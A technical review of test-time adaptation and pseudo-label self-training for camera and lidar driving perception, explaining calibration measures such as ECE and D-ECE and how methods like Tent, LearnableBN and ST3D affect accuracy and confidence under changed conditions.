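# Test-time adaptation and pseudo-label self-training in driving perception, and their effect on calibration

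## Confidence, calibration and changed conditions in driving perception

Driving perception is the software that turns a vehicle's camera images, laser scans and radar returns into a description of where the road runs, what is on it and how far away each thing is. Developers train this software on labeled recordings, and its accuracy falls in weather, in places or with sensors that the recordings did not include. Labeling data from the new conditions is expensive, but vehicles collect unlabeled data whenever they drive. Two families of methods therefore update the perception model using its own predictions. Test-time adaptation does this while the model is in use. Self-training treats the predictions as if they were true labels, called pseudo-labels, and usually works in repeated rounds on a stored set of recordings.

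Researchers mostly judge test-time adaptation and self-training methods by accuracy. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The vehicle relies on that confidence when it acts, and many adaptation methods also use it to select the pseudo-labels they train on next.

### Two tasks and their confidence scores

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. Semantic segmentation of camera images gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. The labels for it are costly because, as Toldo, Maracani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation*, somebody has to annotate each image pixel by pixel. For each pixel the network computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

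$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For each pixel, the model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the pixel's confidence. The standard accuracy score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly labeled pixels by the number of pixels that the model or the ground truth assigns to that class, then averages the results over classes.

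The second task is 3D object detection from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. A detector places boxes in this cloud, each with a class, a center, a size, an orientation and a score between 0 and 1. The score should be the probability that a real object of that class is there. Whether a box counts as correct depends on a matching rule. Some benchmarks require a minimum overlap with the true box, while nuScenes uses the distance between the two centers. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the nuScenes rule with a limit of two meters.

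Other parts of the vehicle's software take these scores as input. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame and commonly ignores those below a score threshold. Sensor fusion weighs the camera's evidence against that of lidar or radar. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle lies ahead. The planner chooses speed and path from the tracked objects, so it may have no record of a pedestrian whose box fell below the tracker's threshold. Beemelmanns and colleagues warn that passing miscalibrated scores to tracking and planning might make the vehicle's behavior brittle and raise risk. Their warning is plausible, but their experiments stop at the detector's output and do not test braking or steering.

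### Calibration and its measures

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. Let $\hat Y$ be the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Then

$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. A model is overconfident if fewer are right than its confidence implies, and underconfident if more are.

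A reliability diagram makes this visible. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, which is one reason for wanting a single number. Expected calibration error (ECE) supplies it. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_m$,

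$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf their average confidence.

Detectors need a variant, because accuracy has no clear meaning for them: nobody can count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, put precision in its place, the share of reported boxes that match a real object. The result is detection ECE (D-ECE):

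$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Their full version also bins the boxes by position and size. Later work often uses the simpler form above, which bins by confidence alone.

Take a detector that reports 1,000 boxes, in three bins:

| Boxes | Confidence | Precision | Gap | Share of boxes × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
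| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| **1,000** | | | | **0.075** |

The D-ECE is 0.075, or 7.5%. The detector is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest. Because the formula takes absolute values, these errors add up rather than cancel, and the D-ECE does not show their direction.

Two further measures score each prediction separately and need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

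$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class $y_i$ of input $x_i$. It punishes confident mistakes heavily: a true class that received probability 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum, one that received 0.05 adds 3.0, and one that received 0.001 adds 6.9. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. For one prediction over $K$ classes,

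$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,(p_k - y_k)^2,$$

with $y_k = 1$ for the true class and 0 for the others.

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) stress in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* In the example above, 735 of the 1,000 boxes are correct. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.735 would have a D-ECE of zero, but its scores would not help distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones. Ovadia and colleagues also note that NLL can overemphasize very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to rare events. Both rules measure accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve on them by getting more answers right while its confidence remains skewed.

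Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-100, an image classification dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. During one stretch of training, the test error of a 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on the same test images got worse. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. A gain in mIoU or detection accuracy after adaptation is therefore not evidence of better calibration.

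### What a low calibration error can hide

Road scenes contain far more road and cars than bicycles, so a plain average mostly reflects the common classes. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore computed each metric per class on nuScenes and averaged the results. Their lidar detector's D-ECE was 10.1% when they rescaled its scores the same way for all classes and 2.3% when they rescaled each class separately. For driving segmentation, *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) also averages ECE over classes.

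Heavily populated confidence ranges can cause a related distortion by dominating ECE, which weights each bin by its size. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) raises this problem for segmentation. In detection, scores cluster near 0 and 1, according to *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023), and the many boxes with scores close to 0 can outweigh the rest. The measured calibration error then depends heavily on the score below which an evaluation discards boxes. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged their results over twelve such cut-offs, from 0.05 to 0.60.

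The matching rule matters as much. Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With the same detector and scores, D-ECE was 19.2% when a correct box needed an overlap of 0.6 with the true one, and 32.5% when it needed 0.75. With another detector, they found that the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. Calibration errors from studies with different bins, cut-offs or matching rules are therefore not comparable, and only differences within one study are good evidence.

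The most serious omission from D-ECE for driving is the missed object, which has no score and so cannot enter the calculation. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) note in *Cal-DETR* that D-ECE compares confidence with precision and leaves out recall, the share of real objects found. Suppose that the 735 correct boxes in the example each match a different object. The detector missed 65 objects if the scenes contain 800, and 765 if they contain 1,500, but the D-ECE is 0.075 in both cases. An adapted detector that has stopped reporting distant pedestrians can therefore look well calibrated, so D-ECE needs to be reported with recall or average precision.

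### When conditions change

The source model is the original model, trained on labeled data. The target domain is the new set of conditions, for which only unlabeled data are available. Domain shift is the difference between the training conditions and the target domain. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, sort these shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for a given input stays the same, as when a model trained in clear weather meets fog or snow. In conditional shift, the make-up of a class changes, as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training but means trucks in use. In concept shift, the same features call for a different answer, as when a road surface that is safe when dry becomes unsafe when wet. Most adaptation methods address covariate shift.

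Distribution shift worsens calibration as well as accuracy, even in models that are not adapted. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three strengths, to nuScenes data. The average D-ECE of their uncorrected lidar detector rose from 15.5% to 22.5%, and that of their camera detector from 8.6% to 13.0%. In image classification, Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as distortion grew stronger, across 80 combinations of distortion and intensity. Ideally, a model's confidence would fall with its accuracy, so that the rest of the system could allow for the loss. Because an unadapted model is already poorly calibrated under shift, an adapted model should be compared with an unadapted one under the same shift.

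Seven datasets recur in the experiments on driving:

- **GTA5**: synthetic street images with pixel labels, from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.
- **Cityscapes**: real daytime street images with pixel labels, mostly from German cities.
- **ACDC**: real road images with pixel labels, in fog, rain, snow and at night.
- **KITTI**: camera and lidar recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany.
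- **nuScenes**: recordings from Boston and Singapore with six cameras, lidar and radar.
- **Waymo**: a large set of camera and lidar recordings from several American cities.
- **K-Radar**: radar, lidar and camera recordings from South Korea, many of them in bad weather.

Pairs of these datasets represent changes in conditions. Going from GTA5 to Cityscapes tests a change from simulation to reality, going from Cityscapes to ACDC tests a change in weather and light, and going from Waymo to KITTI tests a change in country and lidar.

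### Four settings for adaptation

Adaptation methods differ in the data they use and in when the weights change.

| Setting | Data used while adapting | When the weights change | What happens to the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline domain adaptation | Labeled source data and unlabeled target data | Before deployment | They stay fixed in use |
| Source-free adaptation | A stored set of unlabeled target data | Before the final predictions, over many passes | They stay fixed afterwards |
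| Test-time adaptation with reset | The current input or small batch | During use | The system discards them before the next input |
| Continual test-time adaptation | The current input or small batch | During use, often one step per batch | They carry forward through the whole stream |

Adaptation methods differ most sharply in whether they use source data. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) compares training losses and shows that offline domain adaptation includes a term for the labeled source images, so true labels keep correcting the model throughout adaptation. Source-free and test-time methods have only a loss on unlabeled target data, so every correction comes from the model itself or from general assumptions about what good predictions look like.

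Papers use these terms differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) counts source-free adaptation as one form of test-time adaptation, alongside methods that treat each batch independently and online methods that reuse what they learned from earlier batches. "Reset" also has more than one meaning. A method may return to the source weights after every input, so that a bad update can affect only one prediction. In the single-domain protocol described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the reset comes only before each new target domain, so errors can build up for as long as that domain lasts. This protocol also requires the method to be told when the domain changes, and a vehicle on the road gets no such signal.

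Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced the continual setting in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* with driving in mind: sun gives way to cloud and then rain, or a car leaves a tunnel and its camera is suddenly overexposed. The model predicts on the current input $x_t$ and then updates its weights $\theta$ for the next one. Maharana and colleagues write the step as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta^{t}), \qquad \theta^{0} = \theta^{S},$$

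where $\theta^S$ are the source weights, $\alpha$ is here the learning rate and $L$ is a loss that needs no labels. Nothing in the equation pulls the weights back towards $\theta^S$. Any such pull is an addition that a particular method has to make.

### Pseudo-labels, mean teachers and batch normalization

In segmentation a pseudo-label is the most probable class at a pixel. In lidar detection, as in the self-training method ST3D, it is a whole box. The model then trains on these labels with an ordinary supervised loss. Since many are wrong, most methods filter or weight them. In the form given by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, the loss at each pixel is

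$$q(p)\cdot \ell_{\text{ce}}\bigl(f_\theta(x),\,\hat y\bigr),$$

where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label, $p$ its confidence, $\ell_{\text{ce}}$ the cross-entropy loss and $q(p)$ a weight that depends on the confidence.

The pseudo-labels often come from a second copy of the network, the mean teacher, which Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) proposed in *Mean teachers are better role models*. The first copy, the student, learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's:

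$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a smoothing factor. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later. At 0.999, the influence of any one student state halves in about 690 steps, so a single bad update barely changes the teacher, but the teacher absorbs a mistake that persists for thousands of steps. When they tested the method on classifying photographed house numbers with only 250 labeled examples, the averaged teacher had an error rate of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for a model that served as its own teacher. The student was kept from drifting by true labels, which a vehicle adapting at test time doesn't have.

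Many test-time methods change only a small part of the network, its batch normalization layers. Such a layer standardizes each internal signal $x$ and then rescales it:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are statistics of the data, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In ordinary use, all of them keep their values from training. An adaptation method can recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on target images, which requires no training, or it can also train $\gamma$ and $\beta$, as the entropy-minimization method Tent does. Even recomputing the statistics can be unreliable in driving, because consecutive frames show nearly the same objects. Maharana and colleagues point out that statistics from such a batch are biased towards whatever is on the road at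 that moment.

### The double role of confidence

Suppose the detector in the worked example now adapts to its new conditions, keeping as pseudo-labels all boxes with a score above 0.9. These are the 500 boxes at 0.95. If their scores were calibrated, 25 of the labels would be wrong, but their precision is 0.85, so 75 are wrong. The next round of training teaches the detector to repeat those 75 mistakes with more confidence, a hazard that Tarvainen and Valpola call confirmation bias. The filter also discards 310 correct boxes from the two lower bins, including the hard cases the detector could have learned most from.

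Miscalibration thus harms both the vehicle's decisions and the choice of training data, and poorly chosen data can make the decisions worse. Yet 425 of the 500 labels are correct, and they were produced without human annotation in conditions the source model was not trained on.

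## The case for minimizing entropy at test time

Like pseudo-labeling, entropy minimization relies on a model's confident predictions being mostly right. Instead of discarding the uncertain ones, it uses every prediction and trains the model to be more certain of whatever it already favors. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities $p_k$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. A pixel with probabilities of 0.7 for road, 0.2 for sidewalk and 0.1 for terrain has an entropy of 0.80. If those probabilities change to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.22. This change lowers the loss whether or not the pixel shows road, so minimizing entropy is justified only if there is reason to expect that the favored class is usually correct.

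### Boundaries where data are sparse

Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, supplied that reason for classifiers with a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. They start from a negative result: unlabeled inputs teach a classifier nothing unless one assumes something about how inputs relate to classes. Their assumption is that the classes overlap little. Examples then form groups with gaps between them, and the true class boundaries run through the gaps. Inputs close to a model's boundary get nearly even probabilities and therefore high entropy. Lowering the total entropy pushes the boundary away from places where many inputs lie and into a sparse region. Training maximizes

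$$C(\theta) = \sum_{\text{labeled}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabeled}} H\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unlabeled data. Grandvalet and Bengio show that a form of self-training is the special case $\lambda = 1$.

They tested the idea on artificial data with two classes. Averaged over 75 setups, the error was 14.9% with the labeled examples alone, 14.1% with the entropy term and 10.4% when every example had a label. Unlabeled data helped most where the classes overlapped least. In another test, they ran the true boundary through the middle of each group, which made the assumption false. The entropy term did no harm there, because cross-validation on the labeled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero.

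For driving, the assumption means that fog changes how cars and pedestrians look without making them look like each other. This is plausible for light fog but less plausible for a dark shape at the edge of the headlights. A vehicle that adapts in use has no labeled examples from the new conditions, so it cannot detect a failure of the assumption as Grandvalet and Bengio did.

In *ADVENT*, Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018) applied entropy minimization to street scenes. They observed that a segmentation model's predictions have low entropy almost everywhere except along object borders on images like its training data, but high and noisy entropy on images from another domain. They called such a model under-confident on the target domain. It may not be under-confident in the calibration sense, because a model whose confidence falls less than its accuracy is still overconfident, and they measured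 only accuracy.

*ADVENT* is an offline domain adaptation method. Its loss adds the entropy of every target pixel, with a weight of 0.001, to the ordinary loss on labeled source images. In adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, the entropy term gave 32.8% mIoU with an older network (VGG-16), compared with 28.1% for self-training and 30.9% for self-training with balanced classes. With a stronger network it reached 42.3%, compared with 65.1% for training on Cityscapes labels. The main danger is that the model becomes strongly biased towards a few classes, which happened when Vu and colleagues gave the entropy term too much weight and entropy fell too quickly. On a second synthetic dataset, they countered this bias by penalizing the model for predicting a class much more rarely than it occurs in the source labels, which raised mIoU from 27.5% to 30.4%.

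### Tent, step by step

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) drops the source data and the supervised loss, and minimizes only the entropy of the model's predictions. The justification comes from image classification. On corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and error. The method requires a trained model that outputs probabilities and contains normalization layers.

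1. Discard the stored mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of every batch normalization layer. Freeze all weights except the layers' scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$.
2. Run the current batch through the network. Each layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from this batch and normalizes with them.
3. Output the resulting predictions.
4. Compute the entropy of the predictions over the batch.
5. Take one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower that entropy.
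6. Continue with the next batch, which is the first to benefit from the step.

The new statistics therefore affect the current batch, while the gradient step takes effect from the next batch. Running the network again after the step would apply the update to the current batch too, but requires extra computation.

Wang and colleagues update only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the weights. They restrict the update because the weights are all that remains of the training data, and changing them freely could destroy what the model has learned. A model can also minimize the entropy of a single prediction trivially, by giving the favored class all the probability. But each scale or shift acts on a whole channel for every input in the batch, so the update has to suit many predictions together. In their image classification tests, updating all the weights never improved on the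 source model, and updating only the last layer improved results briefly and then made them worse. The restriction can also limit how much a model gains from better labels. *From Question to Exploration* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced a growing share of the pseudo-labels in segmentation with true labels. Models that could update weights outside the normalization layers improved a great deal, while a model that could update only those layers hardly gained.

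Wang and colleagues report one experiment on street scenes, which adapts a convolutional network from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The source model reached 28.8% mIoU. Updating only the normalization statistics raised this to 31.4%, and full Tent raised it to 35.8%. In these offline results, the model adapted to the target images before predicting on them. When it instead adapted to one image at a time, taking ten steps per image and resetting after each, it reached 36.4%. A single image can serve as a batch in segmentation because the model makes a prediction for every pixel.

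The Tent paper also reports failures, all in image classification. On a hard shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It brought no gain on two test sets with natural, subtle shifts, which other researchers had made by repeating the original data collection.

### New statistics and entropy gradients

Tent combines two changes that may affect confidence in opposite ways. It recomputes the normalization statistics without optimizing any objective, so this step doesn't reward confidence. It also minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions, which by definition rewards confident ones.

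The best evidence on batch-normalization statistics comes from image classification. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) changed only these statistics. They argue that shifted images push the network's internal signals outside the ranges seen in training, where its outputs are unreliable, and that normalizing with the new batch brings the signals back. On corrupted photographs, confidence fell slightly and accuracy at a given confidence rose, so calibration improved. On a re-collected ImageNet test set, ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.065, although accuracy also fell, from 62.0% to 58.3%. With a model pre-trained on 300 million images, new statistics made results worse. Nado and colleagues suspect that the model's stored statistics already covered many of the corruptions.

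The entropy step behaves differently. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on photographs with heavy simulated snow, again in image classification. The model's uncertainty dropped quickly. Its accuracy rose briefly, then fell until the model collapsed, and leaving out the most uncertain images did not prevent this.

Yi and colleagues separated the two ingredients on driving images, with a transformer network and one image per batch. The figures are mIoU in percent:

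| Method | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow | Foggy Cityscapes | Rainy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.2 | 39.5 | 59.7 | 57.6 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| New statistics only | 62.0 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 65.9 |
| Entropy step only | 68.1 | 39.4 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| Both (Tent) | 63.3 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 73.9 | 66.8 |

Replacing the stored statistics with new ones lowered accuracy in all six conditions, by as much as 6.2 points. The entropy step recovered some of that accuracy, but when the stored statistics were kept, it changed accuracy by at most half a point. Tent therefore did poorly in this test, mostly because of the new statistics. Yi and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how Tent affects confidence.

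### Small batches and consecutive frames

A layer's statistics are averages over every position in every image in the batch. Nado and colleagues needed batches of about 100 independently drawn images to get most of the benefit. A camera at 30 frames per second takes more than three seconds to deliver 100 frames, and consecutive frames bias the statistics towards whatever is on the road. A gray truck that fills the image can shift a channel's mean in the same way as fog.

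A common remedy is to blend the stored statistics with those of the current batch:

$$\mu = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

and likewise for the variance. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) introduced the source statistics as a prior in this way for image classification. For driving, *Continual BatchNorm Adaptation (CBNA) for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) blends them afresh with every single image, so that the network can follow a sudden change such as the entrance to a tunnel. The *Technical Report for ICCV 2023 Visual Continual Learning Challenge* (2023) combines blending with Tent's entropy step and adjusts the weight $\rho$ over time.

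The effect of batch size varies between experiments. *Unsupervised BatchNorm Adaptation (UBNA)* (2020) adapted the statistics of a segmentation network trained on synthetic images to consecutive video frames from Stuttgart. This gave a gain of about 3% over the unadapted network at every batch size tried, from one frame to ten. Yi and colleagues tested the same range and found that larger batches helped, but never enough to beat the source model. The UBNA network had not been trained on real images, so even rough statistics from Stuttgart improved it, whereas Yi and colleagues started from a strong model that already scored 68.2% in fog.

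### From pixels to boxes

For segmentation, the entropy loss is the average of the entropy at each pixel. Large surfaces such as road and sky therefore dominate the loss, which helps explain the bias towards easy classes in *ADVENT*. Lane detection can use a similar loss. One common design divides the image into rows and selects the cell in each row that the lane marking crosses, so each row has its own probability distribution and entropy.

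Entropy minimization is harder to apply to detectors because they score many candidate boxes, most of which contain only background. Vu and colleagues adapted a camera detector from clear to foggy Cityscapes images by minimizing the entropy summed over all candidates, which raised mean average precision from 14.7% to 16.9%. Their adversarial variant, which trains the detector until a second network cannot distinguish its uncertainty on foggy images from that on clear ones, reached 26.2%.

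The formula suggests that minimizing entropy could suppress faint objects. Suppose a candidate box around a distant pedestrian has a probability of 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.7 for background. The direct way to lower its entropy is to raise the probability of background, which removes the pedestrian from the output. D-ECE does not account for such a miss. In *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn that the loss may also raise the scores of badly placed boxes. They add that entropy cannot train the part of the detector that outputs position and size, because these are plain numbers without probabilities.

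### Batch normalization for 3D detection

Liao and colleagues built a method around these difficulties, called LearnableBN. Like the earlier remedies, it blends old and new statistics, but each layer $m$ has its own learned weight $\phi_m$:

$$\mu = (1-\phi_m)\,\mu_{\text{history}} + \phi_m\,\mu_{\text{current}}$$

The weights $\phi_m$ start at 0.00001, so each layer begins very close to its historical statistics. The method trains only these weights and does not update the scales and shifts that Tent changes. After each gradient step, the layer recomputes its statistics with the new $\phi_m$, so the step already benefits the current frame.

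The loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the class scores. The other, geometric confidence maximization, is a counterpart for positions and sizes. It assumes that two candidate boxes belong to the same object if their overlap (IoU) exceeds a threshold, and averages over all such pairs $P$:

$$L_{\text{GCM}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\bigl(1-\text{IoU}_{ij}\bigr)$$

Minimizing the spread of the boxes around one object draws them together, but they can agree and still be in the wrong place, just as a prediction can have low entropy and still be the wrong class.

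Adaptation runs in two stages, the first with a small learning rate and the second with one ten times larger. The method compares the two stages' predictions and uses a frame for adaptation only if the difference is among the lowest 10% so far. It also resets $\phi_m$ to its initial value at the start of each new domain, which requires a signal that the domain has changed.

The main test used nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with simulated corruptions, and BEVFormer, a large detector that merges several camera views into a bird's-eye view. The batch size was one. The table reports the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. A higher score is better. AdaBN and ReviseBN adapt only the statistics. ReviseBN, from *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), was originally used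 for image classification.

| Method | Low light, easy | Low light, hard | Fog, easy | Fog, hard | Motion blur, easy | Motion blur, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.401 | 0.227 | 0.491 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| AdaBN | 0.104 | 0.053 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| ReviseBN | 0.338 | 0.172 | 0.430 | 0.405 | 0.432 | 0.291 |
| Tent | 0.264 | 0.149 | 0.342 | 0.316 | 0.319 | 0.144 |
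| LearnableBN | 0.420 | 0.310 | 0.490 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.333 |

Tent made the detector worse in every condition shown. Liao and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that traditional test-time adaptation becomes unstable as driving models get larger and often makes them worse. LearnableBN improved on the source model in all but one column, and its largest gain was 0.10, in hard motion blur.

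They attribute Tent's losses to overconfidence and the build-up of errors, but they did not measure calibration. In their table, AdaBN, which has no entropy step, did far worse than Tent. This suggests that statistics from a single frame caused much of the damage, as they did for Yi and colleagues.

Model size does not fully explain the results either. Tent raised the score of Sparse4D, another multi-camera detector, under motion blur at all three strengths, from 0.269 to 0.319 in the hardest case. It also improved pedestrian detection with MonoFlex, a single-camera detector, under 11 of 12 corruptions of KITTI. Before adaptation, MonoFlex detected almost no pedestrians under several of these corruptions, so its scores there could hardly fall further. In fog, its average precision rose from 2.3% to 9.9%.

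In an ablation on BEVFormer, the effect of adaptation similarly depended on how good the source model was. With the entropy loss alone, LearnableBN improved the average score in snow, motion blur and low light, where the source model was weak. It reduced the score in fog, in bright light and with coarse colors, where the source model was still fairly good. Adding the geometric loss helped in all six conditions. With the two-stage procedure as well, the score was below the source model's only in bright light, at 0.484 against 0.491. Without labels on the vehicle, it is hard to tell whether the source model is weak or still fairly good in the current conditions.

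### Speed and cost on the vehicle

Tent's practical advantage is that it needs neither source data nor labels and leaves the original training unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer may ship a model without its training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing those data during use may take too much computation. On digit classification, Tent used about 80 times less computation than methods that train jointly on source and target data. It still needs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient for the few weights it adapts, which limits the saving.

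*Real-Time Fully Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bhardwaj, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is fast enough for a car. They applied Tent's method to a lane detector trained in simulation and ran it on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. With the smaller of two networks and a power draw of 60 watts, the chip predicted on each image and adapted to it within 33.3 milliseconds, fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second. Average accuracy was 92.19%, compared with 92.93% for an offline method that also needed the labeled simulation images and ten rounds of training that each took more than an hour on the same chip. Adapting after every image worked better than waiting for two or four, so single-image batches are not always a disadvantage.

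Bhardwaj and colleagues consider the alternative, retraining in the cloud, too slow and too dependent on a connection. A car on a remote road may have no connection, and by the time an updated model arrives, the conditions it was trained for may have passed.

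## The case for self-training on pseudo-labels

Self-training delays adaptation because the model is retrained away from the vehicle. But an offline process can go through all the target recordings many times, compare the labels from different rounds and remove unstable ones. The developer can also test the finished model before releasing it.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) report in *ST3D* that plain self-training, which only alternates between labeling and training, works poorly for lidar detection when the data come from another country or sensor. They attribute this to poor pseudo-labels and redesign each stage to improve them. Much of the later work on lidar builds on ST3D or uses it as a baseline.

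### From source training to the first labels

ST3D begins with the labeled source data. Cars in Waymo are on average about 0.9 meters longer than cars in KITTI, so a detector trained on Waymo draws boxes that are too long for German cars, and self-training would turn those boxes into labels. Random object scaling reduces this source of label noise. For each labeled car, it draws random factors between 0.75 and 1.1 for length, width and height, and stretches or shrinks the box together with the lidar points inside it. A point with coordinates $(p^l, p^w, p^h)$ along the axes of the box moves to

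$$(r_l\,p^l,\; r_w\,p^w,\; r_h\,p^h).$$

The detector therefore trains on cars of many sizes and relies less on the typical size in the source data. The method needs no information about the target domain.

The trained detector then runs on the unlabeled target recordings, and ST3D selects which of the predicted boxes to use as labels. The classification score is not enough to select them, because it only measures confidence that a box contains a car. Lidar often captures just the near side of a vehicle, so a detector can be nearly certain that a car is present and still misjudge its length or heading. Pseudo-labels are used to train position and size as well as class, so a badly fitting box is a wrong label even when its class is right.

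Yang and colleagues therefore added a small branch to the network that predicts how much each box overlaps the true one. With $u$ for the predicted overlap and $\hat u$ for the actual overlap, the branch learns by minimizing

$$L_{\text{IoU}} = -\hat u \log u - (1-\hat u)\log(1-u).$$

The predicted overlap followed the true quality of the boxes much more closely than the classification score did. However, $\hat u$ comes from true boxes only on source data. During self-training it comes from the pseudo-labels, so the branch learns to predict agreement with earlier labels, which may be wrong.

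Two thresholds on the predicted overlap sort the boxes:

| Predicted overlap | Decision | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | Accept | The box becomes a label |
| From 0.25 to 0.6 | Ignore | The region does not count towards the loss |
| Below 0.25 | Discard | The region counts as background |

With a single threshold, every doubtful box would count as either a car or background. The middle category postpones that decision to a later round, when the detector may be more confident. A real car that scores below 0.25 still becomes background, so the next round trains the detector to miss it.

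### Merging labels across rounds

Self-training runs for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and ST3D relabels the recordings every two epochs. Because the number of boxes fluctuates from one round of labeling to the next, ST3D compares each new set of labels with a memory bank of earlier ones. If an old and a new box overlap by at least 0.1, it keeps the one with the higher score. It does not average them, because averaging two boxes with very different headings would produce a box that matches neither.

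Boxes without a match go through a vote. A new box enters the bank immediately. An old box stays in use after its first round without a match, is marked as ignored after the second in a row, and leaves the bank after the third. Removing this vote lowered average precision for cars on KITTI from 73.4% to 70.9%.

Finally, the detector trains on the accepted boxes. Most of these are easy cases, because the detector was already confident about them, and a model that trains only on easy cases soon stops improving. ST3D makes them harder by randomly rotating and rescaling whole scenes and single objects. It increases the range of these changes by 20% from each of its six training stages to the next, so the final range is about two and a half times the first.

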